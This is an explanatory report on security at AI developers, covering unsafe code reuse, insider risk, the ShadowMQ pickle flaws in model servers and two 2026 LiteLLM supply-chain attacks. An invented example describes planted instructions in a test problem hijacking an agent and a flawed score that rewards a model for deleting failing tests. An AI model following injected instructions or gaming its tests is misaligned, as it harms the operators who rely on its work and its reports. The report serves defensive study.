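# Computer security at AI developers: unsafe code reuse and insider risk

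## How AI developers share code and access, and what can go wrong

AI developers are the companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Computer security at these companies, much as at any software company, concerns who can reach the files and machines and what the programs on those machines can do. Two habits of AI research make it harder. Researchers put experiments together quickly, largely from code that someone else wrote or that once served another purpose, and companies give many employees wide access so that the experiments can go ahead. Both habits are reasonable and usually cause no harm, but when something does go wrong, the cause can be as simple as a copied file or an old access key left in a script.

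### What a developer has to protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Someone who steals a copy of them can run the model without paying to train it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less for a trained model to process a thousand tokens (fragments of words).

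Weights are easier to defend in some ways because the files run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and shows up in network traffic. Few jobs require reading the weights directly, since a researcher who wants a model's answers can send it questions through an interface that returns only text. For the remaining cases, Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights. This is an example of two-person approval, which requires a second person to confirm a sensitive action before it happens. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends such rules in its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices to guard against honest errors as well as malicious acts.

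Algorithmic insights are harder to secure. These are the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, such as a better way of cleaning training data or a change that makes a model cheaper to run. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that this knowledge sits in code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads. Many people need it for their work, from the researchers who test an idea to the operations staff who keep the model running. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A thief needs computing power, data and engineers to use an insight, more so than to use stolen weights, but a thief who has them can apply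 the insight to every model they train afterwards.

Much of this knowledge also exists as training code, the programs that prepare data, run the training and score the results. Some companies keep it in a monorepo, a single store that holds most of a company's code. An engineer with access to a monorepo, or anyone who takes over that engineer's account, can search and copy much of the code that colleagues have written.

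A credential is a password, key or token that proves its holder may use a system. Programs hold credentials too, since a script that copies files to a server every night has to log in. The server checks the key but cannot detect whether the holder is using it for its original purpose. A credential therefore gives whoever holds it access to everything it opens for as long as it works. The Frontier Model Forum advises firms to avoid credentials that never expire, and Anthropic requires a new login every hour for its most privileged cloud accounts.

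Under least privilege, the standard rule for granting access, each person or program gets only the access its task needs. The rule is awkward to apply in research because researchers often cannot predict which datasets or machines they will need in a few days. If every request takes two days to approve, people ask for more access than they need and keep it.

### Why researchers reuse code

Many experiments lead nowhere, so few researchers want to spend a week writing clean software for an idea they may soon abandon. Instead, they start from code that already runs.

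AI developers often reuse code from open-source libraries, which are collections of code published for anyone to use. A library that a program relies on is called a dependency, and it is usually downloaded automatically. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a researcher who picks one package may install dozens that she has never heard of. If a program always downloads the newest version of a package, its code can also change without anyone at the company touching it. This makes popular packages attractive targets for supply-chain attacks, in which attackers compromise software to reach the people who install it. Attackers compromised one such package, LiteLLM, twice in 2026.

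Unlike a dependency, a copied file has no link back to its source, so it receives neither malicious updates nor fixes. If the original author fixes a flaw, every copy keeps the flaw until somebody notices. The ShadowMQ flaws spread between AI model servers through copied code.

Old internal scripts get the least scrutiny of all, I suspect in any company, because a colleague wrote them and they worked.

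 They worked in one particular setting, though, and the person who copies one may know little about that setting.

Researchers reuse other people's tasks as well as their tools. A training environment is a task with an automatic scoring rule, used to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at the task, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers write some environments themselves and buy others from outside firms. When they buy one, they also get any mistakes in its scoring rule.

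Outside firms also supply environments for testing finished models. These normally rely on a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems. The isolation depends on the sandbox's settings, which another company may have chosen if the sandbox was purchased. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents of unauthorised access to a misconfiguration of this kind.

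Researchers still have good reason to reuse code. A widely used library has usually been tested far more than anything a researcher could write in an afternoon, and RAND warns organisations with basic security that home-made security tools are more likely to add weaknesses than to remove them. RAND's most basic set of protections includes checking that outside software is reputable before anyone builds it in. This check helps against dubious packages but does little about a colleague's script, because researchers already trust it.

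### Who counts as an insider

An insider is an employee, contractor or supplier whom an organisation has trusted with access and whose actions can harm it. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also counts former staff and people who only know the organisation's secrets. Contractors are an important group of insiders at AI developers, which pay outside firms to label data and rate answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few such contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. Someone who writes a free library and has never dealt with a company that uses it is not an insider there, even though the library runs with the access of whoever installed it.

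People usually picture an insider threat as a malicious insider, someone who means to do harm or to profit from it, such as an engineer who takes trade secrets to a competitor or a dismissed employee who deletes files. CISA also includes people who work with an outside criminal or spy. Alger (2026) quotes a security executive who adds people acting under coercion. "Malicious" describes them poorly, since they may be unwilling, but they know what they are doing and the same controls apply to them.

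A careless insider causes harm without intending it. CISA divides careless insiders into negligent people, who generally know the rules but ignore them, and people who cause harm by accident, such as by sending a confidential document to a mistyped address. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) also includes unintended harm, defining insider threat as access used "either maliciously or unintentionally".

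An outsider can also compromise an honest insider. A criminal might steal an employee's password with a fake login page, or take control of her laptop, and then act under her name. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as staff or take over their devices. When CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026, it added material on AI used to manipulate or deceive, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

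An insider's carelessness can quickly lead to a compromised account. If an engineer installs a malicious package without checking it, an outsider may have her credentials a minute later. CISA similarly said in a January 2026 press release, quoted by MeriTalk, that negligence and simple errors can give adversaries a way in.

It is useful to class an engineer who reuses code without checking what it does as an insider threat, even if she was just trying to get her work done, because the harm comes through access that the company gave her. She may not have broken any rule, in which case her mistake is closer to what CISA calls an accident than to what it calls negligence. A faulty script that would endanger only a student's home computer can endanger the company's servers when she runs it, because she works next to them and has the company's keys. Some defences work whatever her motives. Least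 privilege, for example, limits the damage from a mistake just as it limits the damage from theft. Background checks and managers watching for grudges don't help, because she has no bad intentions to detect.

### How reused code creates unintended capabilities

An unintended capability is something a system can do, because of its code, permissions or training, that its builders did not intend. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, distinguishes an AI model, which is the trained network with its weights, from a system, which is the model connected to data, software and users. A harmless model can become part of a dangerous system if the software around it has the wrong powers.

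Reused code can create such a capability in at least four ways, all of which appear in the following invented example. Priya, a researcher, wants to test whether a model can repair broken software by itself. She needs an agent, a program in which the model chooses a command, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. In the monorepo, she finds a deployment script that her colleague Tom wrote the year before to install new versions of the company's chatbot every night. It already receives jobs, logs in to machines, runs commands and reports whether they worked. Priya copies it and replaces Tom's fixed list of commands with whatever the model proposes. She reads only the forty lines she has to change, leaves the other six hundred as they are, and has the agent running by evening.

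**It runs instructions from strangers.** Tom's script waits for messages from another machine and unpacks them with a method that also executes any commands hidden inside. On Tom's closed network, only one trusted machine could send messages. Priya puts her copy on a cloud server that accepts connections from the internet, so that a collaborator at a university can submit test problems. Now anyone who finds the address can run commands on her server. A stranger can also write instructions into the text of a test problem, and the model may follow them when it reads the problem.

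**The reused script carries permissions from its old use.** It logs in with a key that can replace the software on the company's public servers. Tom needed that access every night, but Priya's experiment needs only one folder of broken programs. Because the key came with the file, her agent can overwrite the chatbot that customers use, even though nobody decided to allow this. A new key limited to the one folder would have applied least privilege and prevented the problem.

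**The script keeps an old default behaviour.** Tom's script ran at three in the morning, when nobody was awake to answer questions, so he set it to reply "yes" whenever a program asked for confirmation. This did no harm because he had tested every command on his list. Priya's agent composes new commands all day, and the script still answers "yes", even when a program asks whether to delete everything in a folder. Approval steps can also weaken without an old script. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that most internal users of Claude Code, its coding agent, automatically approved code changes and simple commands.

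**It can reward a model for deleting tests.** At the end of each run, the script performs a short check and reports success if the check produces no error. This was good enough for Tom, whose commands never touched the check. Priya later uses the same report as the score in a training environment. A model can earn that score by repairing the program or by deleting the failing test, which is often easier. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, so the model may learn to remove tests. Unlike the open connection, the key and the automatic "yes", this fault can change the model's weights, and deleting the script does not reverse that change.

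A sandbox with no route to the internet or the company's servers would have contained much of the trouble on Priya's machine, but it would not have fixed the faulty score. Requiring two people to approve changes to the public chatbot would also have helped, as long as the script's automatic "yes" could not count as the second approval. Without either safeguard, a stranger could send one message to the open server, find Tom's key there, and replace the company's chatbot. The logs would record the change under the account that Tom's script has used every night for a year.

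## ShadowMQ: one unsafe pattern copied between AI model servers

Several programs that companies use to run AI models shared the first fault in Priya's script. They unpacked messages from other processes in a way that could also run commands. In November 2025, Oligo Security, a company that sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, named the pattern ShadowMQ and reported it in six model servers. Oligo attributed the spread to copied code, but its evidence for this is good for two of the six servers and weak for the rest.

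### Why a model server passes messages

A model server loads a model's weights, receives prompts and returns the model's answers. The largest models do not fit on one graphics chip, so the server runs as several processes, often on several machines, and each handles part of the work. The processes must exchange messages about which prompts have arrived and what to calculate next.

ZeroMQ is a free library for sending such messages quickly. It sends bytes, so the programmer has to decide how to convert the program's data into bytes (serialisation) and back again (deserialisation). Pickle, a format built into Python, does both for almost any kind of data, without the programmer having to describe the data first. The Python version of ZeroMQ, pyzmq, includes a function called recv_pyobj that receives a message and deserialises it with pickle in a single call.

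### How loading a pickle runs code

When one process sends another a date in JSON, a plain text format, the message contains the characters of the date, and the receiving program determines how to use them. A pickle of the same date contains an instruction to find the function that makes dates and call it with these values. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, explains that a pickle holds both data and instructions for rebuilding an object, and that Python executes those instructions when it loads the pickle.

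Python does not check that the function makes dates, or that it makes anything. Someone could write a pickle that names Python's print function and the word "hello". When the receiving program loads it, Python calls print with "hello", and the word appears on the receiving machine. The program can inspect the result only after the function has run, so rejecting a result that is not a date does not prevent the call. Printing a word is harmless, but a pickle can just as easily name Python functions that delete files or start other programs.

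Passing pickles between processes on one machine is usually tolerable. If both processes belong to the same user and nobody else can write to the channel between them, anyone who could send a malicious pickle could already run commands as that user, so they gain nothing by sending one. But if a server accepts pickles through a network port (a numbered entry point for traffic from other machines) without requiring a password, anyone who can reach the port can run commands with the server's permissions. On a model server, those permissions may include access to the weights, the customers' prompts and any credentials stored nearby.

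### Six servers with the same fault

Oligo found the first case in Llama Stack, Meta's open-source framework for building applications on its Llama models. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* describes how the framework's default server used pyzmq's recv_pyobj function to read from a socket, a program's end of a network connection. Oligo reported the problem on 29 September 2024, and on 10 October Meta released a fix that replaced pickle with JSON. The maintainer of pyzmq replied that the function was only for trusted sources and that Meta "made an unsafe choice". The project then added a clear warning to its documentation.

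Meta's flaw has two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. The change history in CVEFeed's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024) shows that a CISA programme added the 6.3, although Oligo attributes it to Meta. That rating assumes an attacker who already has some access rights and can do only limited damage. The 9.3 comes from Snyk, another security company, which used a newer version of the scale. The change of scale does not explain the gap, since Snyk gave the flaw 9.8 on the older version that CISA's programme used. If the port is open and requires no password, Snyk's assumptions seem more accurate.

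Oligo then found nearly identical code in five other servers. The table lists all six with their CVE numbers, which are identifiers from a public catalogue of security flaws. The later scores come from OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) for NVIDIA, OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) for vLLM and OSV's *GHSA-7xcv-9j6c-2fmc* (2025) for Modular. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported the status of the last two projects in November 2025.

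| Server | CVE number | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | 6.3 or 9.3 | 10 October 2024, version 0.0.41 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | 8.8 | April 2025, version 0.18.2 |
| vLLM (open source) | CVE-2025-30165 | 8.0 | No patch; newer engine, on by default, lacks the flaw |
| Max Serve (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | 9.3 | June 2025 by Oligo's account; version 25.6 |
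| SGLang (open source) | None listed in November 2025 | None | Incomplete in November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None listed | None | None by November 2025 |

The clearest evidence of copying is in SGLang, where the vulnerable file opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also reports that Modular's server borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. It gives no comparable evidence that NVIDIA or Sarathi-Serve copied the code, or that the code passed from Meta to vLLM. The Hacker News called Meta's flaw the root cause of the series, but Oligo's account establishes only that it was the first one Oligo found. Programmers at NVIDIA could easily have made the mistake on their own, since the same shortcut was available to everyone who used pyzmq. This matters because tracking copied files doesn't address mistakes that programmers make independently.

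### Oligo's account against the projects' own

Oligo describes the vLLM flaw as critical and fixed. The maintainers' own description, reproduced in NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, a page of the US government's vulnerability database, differs on both points. They decided not to fix the flaw. It affects only an old engine, which was already off by default, and only when a single model is split across several machines, which they do not expect to be common. The vulnerable machines connect outwards to a primary machine, so an attacker must first take over that machine or redirect the traffic. The maintainers advised anyone who still uses this setup to keep it on a secure network.

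For NVIDIA's server, Oligo cites a score of 9.3 from the US database, while OpenCVE lists 8.8. More importantly, NVIDIA's description, as quoted by GCVE (2025), says an attacker needs "local access" to the server, which is a much stricter condition than being able to reach an open port over the internet. Modular's flaw can be exploited only if the operator has turned on an experimental option, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-60455 Detail* (2025).

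So Oligo was right about the code but tended to overstate how easily an attacker could reach it. Its most alarming figure, thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, may also overstate the risk, because Oligo found them by the greeting that every ZeroMQ connection sends, and many programs use ZeroMQ without unpickling anything. Oligo says some of the sockets clearly belonged to working model servers but doesn't say how many. It demonstrated attacks on NVIDIA's and Modular's model servers, and its post doesn't describe any real victims.

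Later events proved Oligo right about SGLang, however. In March 2026 the CERT Coordination Center published two more flaws in which SGLang unpickled network messages without checking the sender, and version 0.5.10 fixed them. In May, the center's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described a component that accepted connections on every network address by default. Its *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another pickle flaw on 16 July. The May and July flaws had no patches when the warnings appeared, and the maintainers had not replied. They had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, a compact format for plain data, but pickle was still the default.

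All these flaws depend on optional features, and operators can block access from outside. Still, SGLang's own page lists xAI, NVIDIA and Google Cloud among the organisations that have adopted it, according to Oligo. In July 2026 somebody reported the same recv_pyobj call in LMDeploy, another model server, and its developers released a fix on 19 August, according to HOL's *CVE-2026-76850*. That was almost two years after Meta's fix.

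### How common the ingredients are

Copying code is common in AI software. *Clones in Deep Learning Code* (2021) found more duplicated fragments in deep-learning projects than in traditional software, and the duplicated code was likely to have more defects. In six projects examined manually, 36% of the duplicates were in the code that constructs the model. The study predates today's model servers. Large projects copy code too. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024), a study of open-source software in general, found that more than 11% of file versions appeared as copies in at least one large project.

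Pickle is just as common, and its use isn't limited to messages. Many developers publish model weights as pickle files, so downloading and opening a model can run a stranger's code. *PickleBall* (2025) studied Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, and found that 21% of the models, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded, existed only as pickles. *DITTO* (2026) covered new and popular collections and found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The samples differ, so the two percentages do not show a decline.

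Few of those files appear to be malicious. Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 of them and marked 21 as unsafe. It marked another 2,998, about a third, as "caution", which leaves users to decide whether to use the model.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories about software built on language models, published on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Unsafe deserialisation was involved in 22 of them, second only to code injection, with 24. The study found no type of coding weakness unique to language models. ShadowMQ fits that finding, because security engineers knew pickle was unsafe long before anyone built a model server.

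### Whether fixes follow the code

A fix to shared code reaches users who run it as a maintained dependency and install the new version, but it does not reach copied files. This limits the argument for reuse that many users will find flaws sooner and that one fix will then serve them all. Teams that ran vLLM as a dependency got the safe engine by default when they upgraded. SGLang's developers had copied a file from vLLM, so vLLM's change of engine did not fix their copy. They also had no patch to copy, because vLLM's maintainers never wrote one.

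Studies of open-source software, several of them collected in *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026), suggest that such delays are normal. Ramkisoen and colleagues measured a median delay of 27 weeks before a fix reached other copies of the same file. Wyss and colleagues found 6,292 packages on npm, the main package store for JavaScript, that contained another package without declaring it. Of these, 207 had known flaws that npm's own security check could not detect. In a study by Jahanshahi and colleagues, an analysis of declared dependencies would have revealed only 2.43% of the copying. None of these studies measured model servers, but the cause is the same, since a check of declared dependencies cannot find a file that was not declared.

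This case also weakens the claim about shared scrutiny. The function recv_pyobj had been in pyzmq, a popular and maintained library, for about eight years before Oligo's report led to a clear warning. The delay is perhaps unsurprising, because the function worked as intended and became dangerous only when somebody else connected it to an open port. Someone reviewing pyzmq would not have seen that port, while Llama Stack's reviewers would have seen only a harmless-looking call to a well-known library.

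A copied file isn't exposed to malicious updates, which are the danger with packages such as LiteLLM. But for code that listens on a network, a maintained dependency seems the better choice, because a late fix is most dangerous there.

### Removing the flaw and finding the copies

The most reliable remedy is a format that can hold only data. JSON and msgpack store numbers, text and lists, and cannot specify a function for Python to call. Meta switched to JSON and Modular to msgpack. Using these formats takes more work, because programmers must define what each message contains and write the code that rebuilds it. The vLLM maintainers called their own fix "fairly invasive", which is partly why they did not apply it to the old engine.

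The equivalent for model weights is safetensors, a format that stores arrays of numbers without instructions for rebuilding Python objects. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) advises developers to check that a model performs the same after conversion. *PickleBall* reports that collections offering both pickle and safetensors files receive 1.7 billion downloads a month, and an old script may still load the pickle file instead of the safe copy.

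According to Oligo, NVIDIA kept pickle but authenticated the messages with HMAC, which uses a secret key that both machines hold. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. The receiver has to do this before unpickling, because unpickling a malicious message can run the attacker's code. HMAC blocks messages from anyone without the key, but an attacker who controls a machine that holds the key can still run commands on the others. In vLLM's old engine, the most likely attack comes through a compromised primary machine, so authentication would have helped less than replacing pickle with a safer format.

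Operators who cannot change the code can at least limit who can reach the server by having it listen on one internal address instead of on all its addresses. The CERT Coordination Center recommended this kind of restriction for SGLang while no patch existed.

A company with a monorepo can find copies it doesn't know about by searching all of its code for the dangerous calls, which also finds independent mistakes. Searching for "pickle" alone isn't enough. A file that uses recv_pyobj may never mention pickle, and one of the SGLang flaws from May 2026 used dill, a related Python library whose loading function has a different name. Oligo adds that coding assistants such as ChatGPT repeat common examples whether or not they are safe, so the pattern can also enter a codebase without anyone copying a file. When someone does copy a file, a comment like SGLang's "Adapted from vLLM" is worth keeping,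 preferably with the version number, so that the next engineer knows whose security warnings to follow.

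## LiteLLM: a widely used package compromised twice in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package. In March and again in October 2026, attackers published versions of it that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. Companies whose systems download each new version automatically risk installing a malicious one, whereas developers who copied code between model servers missed later fixes to the original.

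### What LiteLLM does

LiteLLM lets programs use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers. Each provider expects requests in a slightly different form, and LiteLLM translates between them, so a programmer can switch models without rewriting the program. Companies also run it as a gateway, a server that passes their programs' requests to the providers. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, the gateway stores the company's key for every provider it uses, controls who may use which model, and tracks the cost.

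An attacker who controls the gateway gets all of those keys. The security company Check Point found that anyone with an account on a LiteLLM gateway, even a read-only account, could take over the gateway. A second flaw let any user redirect requests to their own server and collect the provider keys. LiteLLM had fixed both flaws by version 1.83.9.

LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month, according to ITPro. Many of those downloads are probably automated systems fetching the same package repeatedly, so it must have far fewer users. They include NVIDIA and Netflix, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026).

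### March: stolen publishing credentials

The first attack began with Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the series of automated steps that test, package and publish each new version. On 19 March, attackers released a malicious version of Trivy that collected credentials from the machines it ran on, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. LiteLLM's pipeline was not set to use a particular version of Trivy, so it installed the malicious one automatically.

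Two further weaknesses let the attackers reach LiteLLM's users. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explained in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that all steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which held permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner did not need to publish anything, but it could read these credentials, much as Priya's agent could use Tom's key.

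On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers put version 1.82.7 on PyPI, the main public store for Python packages, and soon added 1.82.8. They uploaded both directly, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The two versions searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the theft could begin even if no program used LiteLLM.

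A mistake in the malware helped PyPI block the two versions after about 40 minutes. The malicious file started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, until the machine ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the AI company FutureSearch, traced the crash on his own machine to LiteLLM and published his findings. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) noted that the versions had no matching release in LiteLLM's official code repository.

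### Who the March attack reached

CloudSEK, a security company, estimated that the attack exposed about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. These figures are a reconstruction of the exposure and still need independent verification, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK stressed that being on its list does not prove an organisation was compromised. The headline of ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* does not fit well with that caution, because its claim depends on counting every exposed organisation.

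A 153-gigabyte archive of data that thieves actually took during the attack provides somewhat firmer evidence. The security firm Hudson Rock linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. However, a company's domain appearing in the archive doesn't show how much access the thieves gained. The two firms named organisations including NVIDIA and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, both of which develop AI models.

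AI developers can also be exposed through their contractors. A contractor may use a gateway to reach a developer's models, and that gateway then holds the developer's keys. Those keys could be stolen even if the developer checks every package on its own machines. The developer can limit the damage by giving each contractor a separate key that expires, has a spending limit and works only with the models the contractor needs.

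The danger continued after the malicious package was removed, because the stolen credentials kept working until their owners cancelled them. Australian police later charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the criminal group linked to the attack.

### October: one old key

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March. It separated the build steps, replaced its permanent publishing credentials and began signing its releases. By October, only an account tied to one office laptop could publish a release, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. The second attack, which started with a mistake made in May, got past all of these measures.

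On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM published a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform where the company ran AI agents. The team noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. LiteLLM reconstructed what followed in a root-cause analysis dated 23 October, which The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) quotes at length.

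On 10 October, an attacker used the master key to enter the experimental agent platform. Somebody had given the platform a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the whole organisation so that its agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token had no restrictions, so the attacker could now do anything an owner could do in every LiteLLM repository.

The attacker used the owner's token to add commands to LiteLLM's automated workflows that sent out the secrets stored there. This gave the attacker similar tokens for two engineers. At the start of the week of 21 October, LiteLLM relaxed its release rule so that any two engineers could publish a version, one by starting the release and the other by approving it. The company wrote in its analysis, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, that it did this "to accommodate the temporary push for more frequent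 releases".

On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The company's pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). It stayed on PyPI for less than two hours and received about 49,000 downloads, according to the cloud security company Wiz. One company's systems may download a package many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of victims.

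The malware again ran whenever Python started and tried to copy the provider keys stored in LiteLLM gateways. About four and a half hours after the theft, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz connected this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals use a victim's account to run AI models at the victim's expense. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

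Early reports in Help Net Security and IT-Administrator gave a different explanation of how the attacker got in. They repeated LiteLLM's first suspicion, that the attacker had used a recently patched flaw and found the engineers' tokens in log files. LiteLLM has since said that parts of its early updates were inaccurate or incomplete, and it treats the analysis of 23 October as authoritative.

### Which control fits which step

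Each step in the two attacks had a known countermeasure, and LiteLLM had promised or adopted several of them after March.

| Step | Control that could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| March: the pipeline installs the malicious Trivy | Fixed version with a checksum |
| March: Trivy reads the publishing credentials | Separate environments; short-lived credentials |
| March: attackers upload directly to PyPI | Users require a signed build record |
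| May to October: the published master key still works | Revocation, or an expiry date |
| 10 October: the agent platform holds an owner's token | Token limited to proposing changes |
| 21 October: one attacker starts and approves a release | Approval tied to a physical device |
| 21 October: users' systems download 1.107.0 | Fixed version; waiting period; check of the source in the build record |

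A company can also avoid installing a package at all. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the French AI developer Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's servers and doesn't install the package. After the March attack, Jim Fan, an AI director at NVIDIA, recommended small custom-built tools over long chains of dependencies. This is sensible for simple tasks like sending a web request, but RAND's warning about home-made security tools suggests it is less sensible for security.

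### Fixed versions and waiting periods

Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest. Adding a checksum, a short string calculated from a file's contents, makes the pin stricter. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single character in the file gives a completely different string. The installer calculates the checksum of each file it downloads and rejects the file if the result differs from the recorded checksum.

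A version label alone gives weaker protection than a checksum of the code, because somebody with enough access can attach the label to different code. In the Trivy attack, the attackers moved 75 of the 76 labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub to malicious code, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). A project that asked for an old, trusted label could therefore receive the new malware unless it had pinned a checksum instead.

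In March, pinning protected LiteLLM users who ran the company's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and the software it needs. The image used pinned dependencies, so it never installed the malicious versions. In October, pinned dependencies did not help, because the attacker published malicious copies of the whole image and moved general labels such as "latest" to them. A company that had recorded the checksum of an earlier, safe image would have kept using that image.

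A checksum only confirms that a file is the one somebody chose earlier. An engineer who pinned 1.107.0 at noon on 21 October would have recorded the malware's checksum. Pins also have to cover indirect dependencies, since LiteLLM is often installed as part of another package. Pinned versions also become outdated: 1.82.6, the last safe release before the March attack, is older than the version in which, according to ITPro, both flaws described by Check Point were fixed.

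So a company has to update at some point, and a waiting period makes updating safer. The installer ignores any version younger than, say, three days, which gives others time to discover a problem. Even a one-day wait would have avoided all three malicious LiteLLM versions.

If everyone waits, though, perhaps nobody will discover the malware. The October attack is somewhat reassuring, because several security firms spotted the malicious release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid. But a user discovered the March attack because their computer crashed. Malware that didn't crash the computer, or that did nothing for its first month, could outlast a short wait.

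Waiting also delays fixes. After March, FutureSearch stayed a release or two behind and missed a version that already fixed a billing problem. The company absorbed the model costs of its users' work from 4 to 10 June. Delaying security fixes can be dangerous, because attackers can study a published fix to learn what flaw it repairs. LiteLLM responded in October by announcing a private registry that would give organisations the most serious fixes before it published them. Companies that use waiting periods usually need an exception for urgent fixes, and an attacker can try to exploit it by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix.

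### Revoked, short-lived and narrow credentials

Revoking a key means making the server stop accepting it. Deleting the file that contained the key is not enough, because someone may already have copied the key, and code repositories normally keep old versions of files. LiteLLM's master key still worked 136 days after it was published.

xAI had a similar problem in July 2025. Marko Elez, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency, published a script containing a private xAI key that gave access to at least 52 of the company's models. The script disappeared after a security researcher warned him, but the key still worked when the story came out, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *DOGE Denizen Marko Elez Leaked API Key for xAI* (2025).

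People probably neglect revocation because it takes more work than deletion. Revoking a key breaks every program that still uses it, so somebody has to find those programs first and give them a new key. A key with an expiry date stops working even if nobody remembers to revoke it. If LiteLLM's master key had expired after 30 days, it would have been useless by the end of June.

After the March attack, LiteLLM began publishing with short-lived credentials through a PyPI service called Trusted Publishing. The project tells PyPI in advance which automated workflow may publish its releases. When that workflow runs, PyPI checks its identity and issues a temporary credential. This would have blocked the March attack in the form it took, because there would have been no permanent publishing password for the malicious scanner to steal. It did not help in October, because the attacker ran the approved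 workflow and PyPI issued the credential as usual.

A narrower GitHub token would have made more difference. The agent platform only needed to propose changes for an engineer to accept or reject. With a token limited to that, the attacker could still have proposed malicious code, which a reviewer might have accepted by mistake, but could not have changed the release workflow or collected other people's tokens. Narrow tokens apply the principle of least privilege, but they take some effort to set up, and people are most tempted to skip that effort when they are running an experiment.

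### When one attacker holds two people's tokens

Two-person approval relies on two accounts belonging to two people. This is a reasonable assumption when the danger is a dishonest or careless employee, since a colleague has to agree to the action. It fails if an outsider has stolen both colleagues' tokens. GitHub received a valid request from one engineer's account and a valid approval from another's, and could not detect that the same attacker had sent both.

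LiteLLM's earlier rule relied on a single account, but it was better in this respect because the attacker would have needed the office laptop as well as a token. A company can combine the two ideas by requiring each approver to touch a physical security key, a small device that proves its owner is present. A token copied from a server would then be useless for approving a release.

IT-Administrator reported that the attacker used the owner's token to switch off a safeguard on LiteLLM's code and force in an altered release workflow. Someone with that access might have bypassed the laptop requirement too, although it would have taken more work and might have alerted somebody. Releases would be safer if no single account, including an owner's, could change the release rules.

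### Signed build records

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework for showing where software came from. It centers on a build record, which names the source code, the system that built the package and the package's checksum. The first level requires a project to provide this record. The second requires a hosted build service that signs the record, so others can detect forgery. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps.

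A user who required a valid SLSA record would have rejected the March versions, because the attackers uploaded them without using LiteLLM's pipeline. Soon after that attack, LiteLLM announced that it was adding SLSA records so that users could verify its releases.

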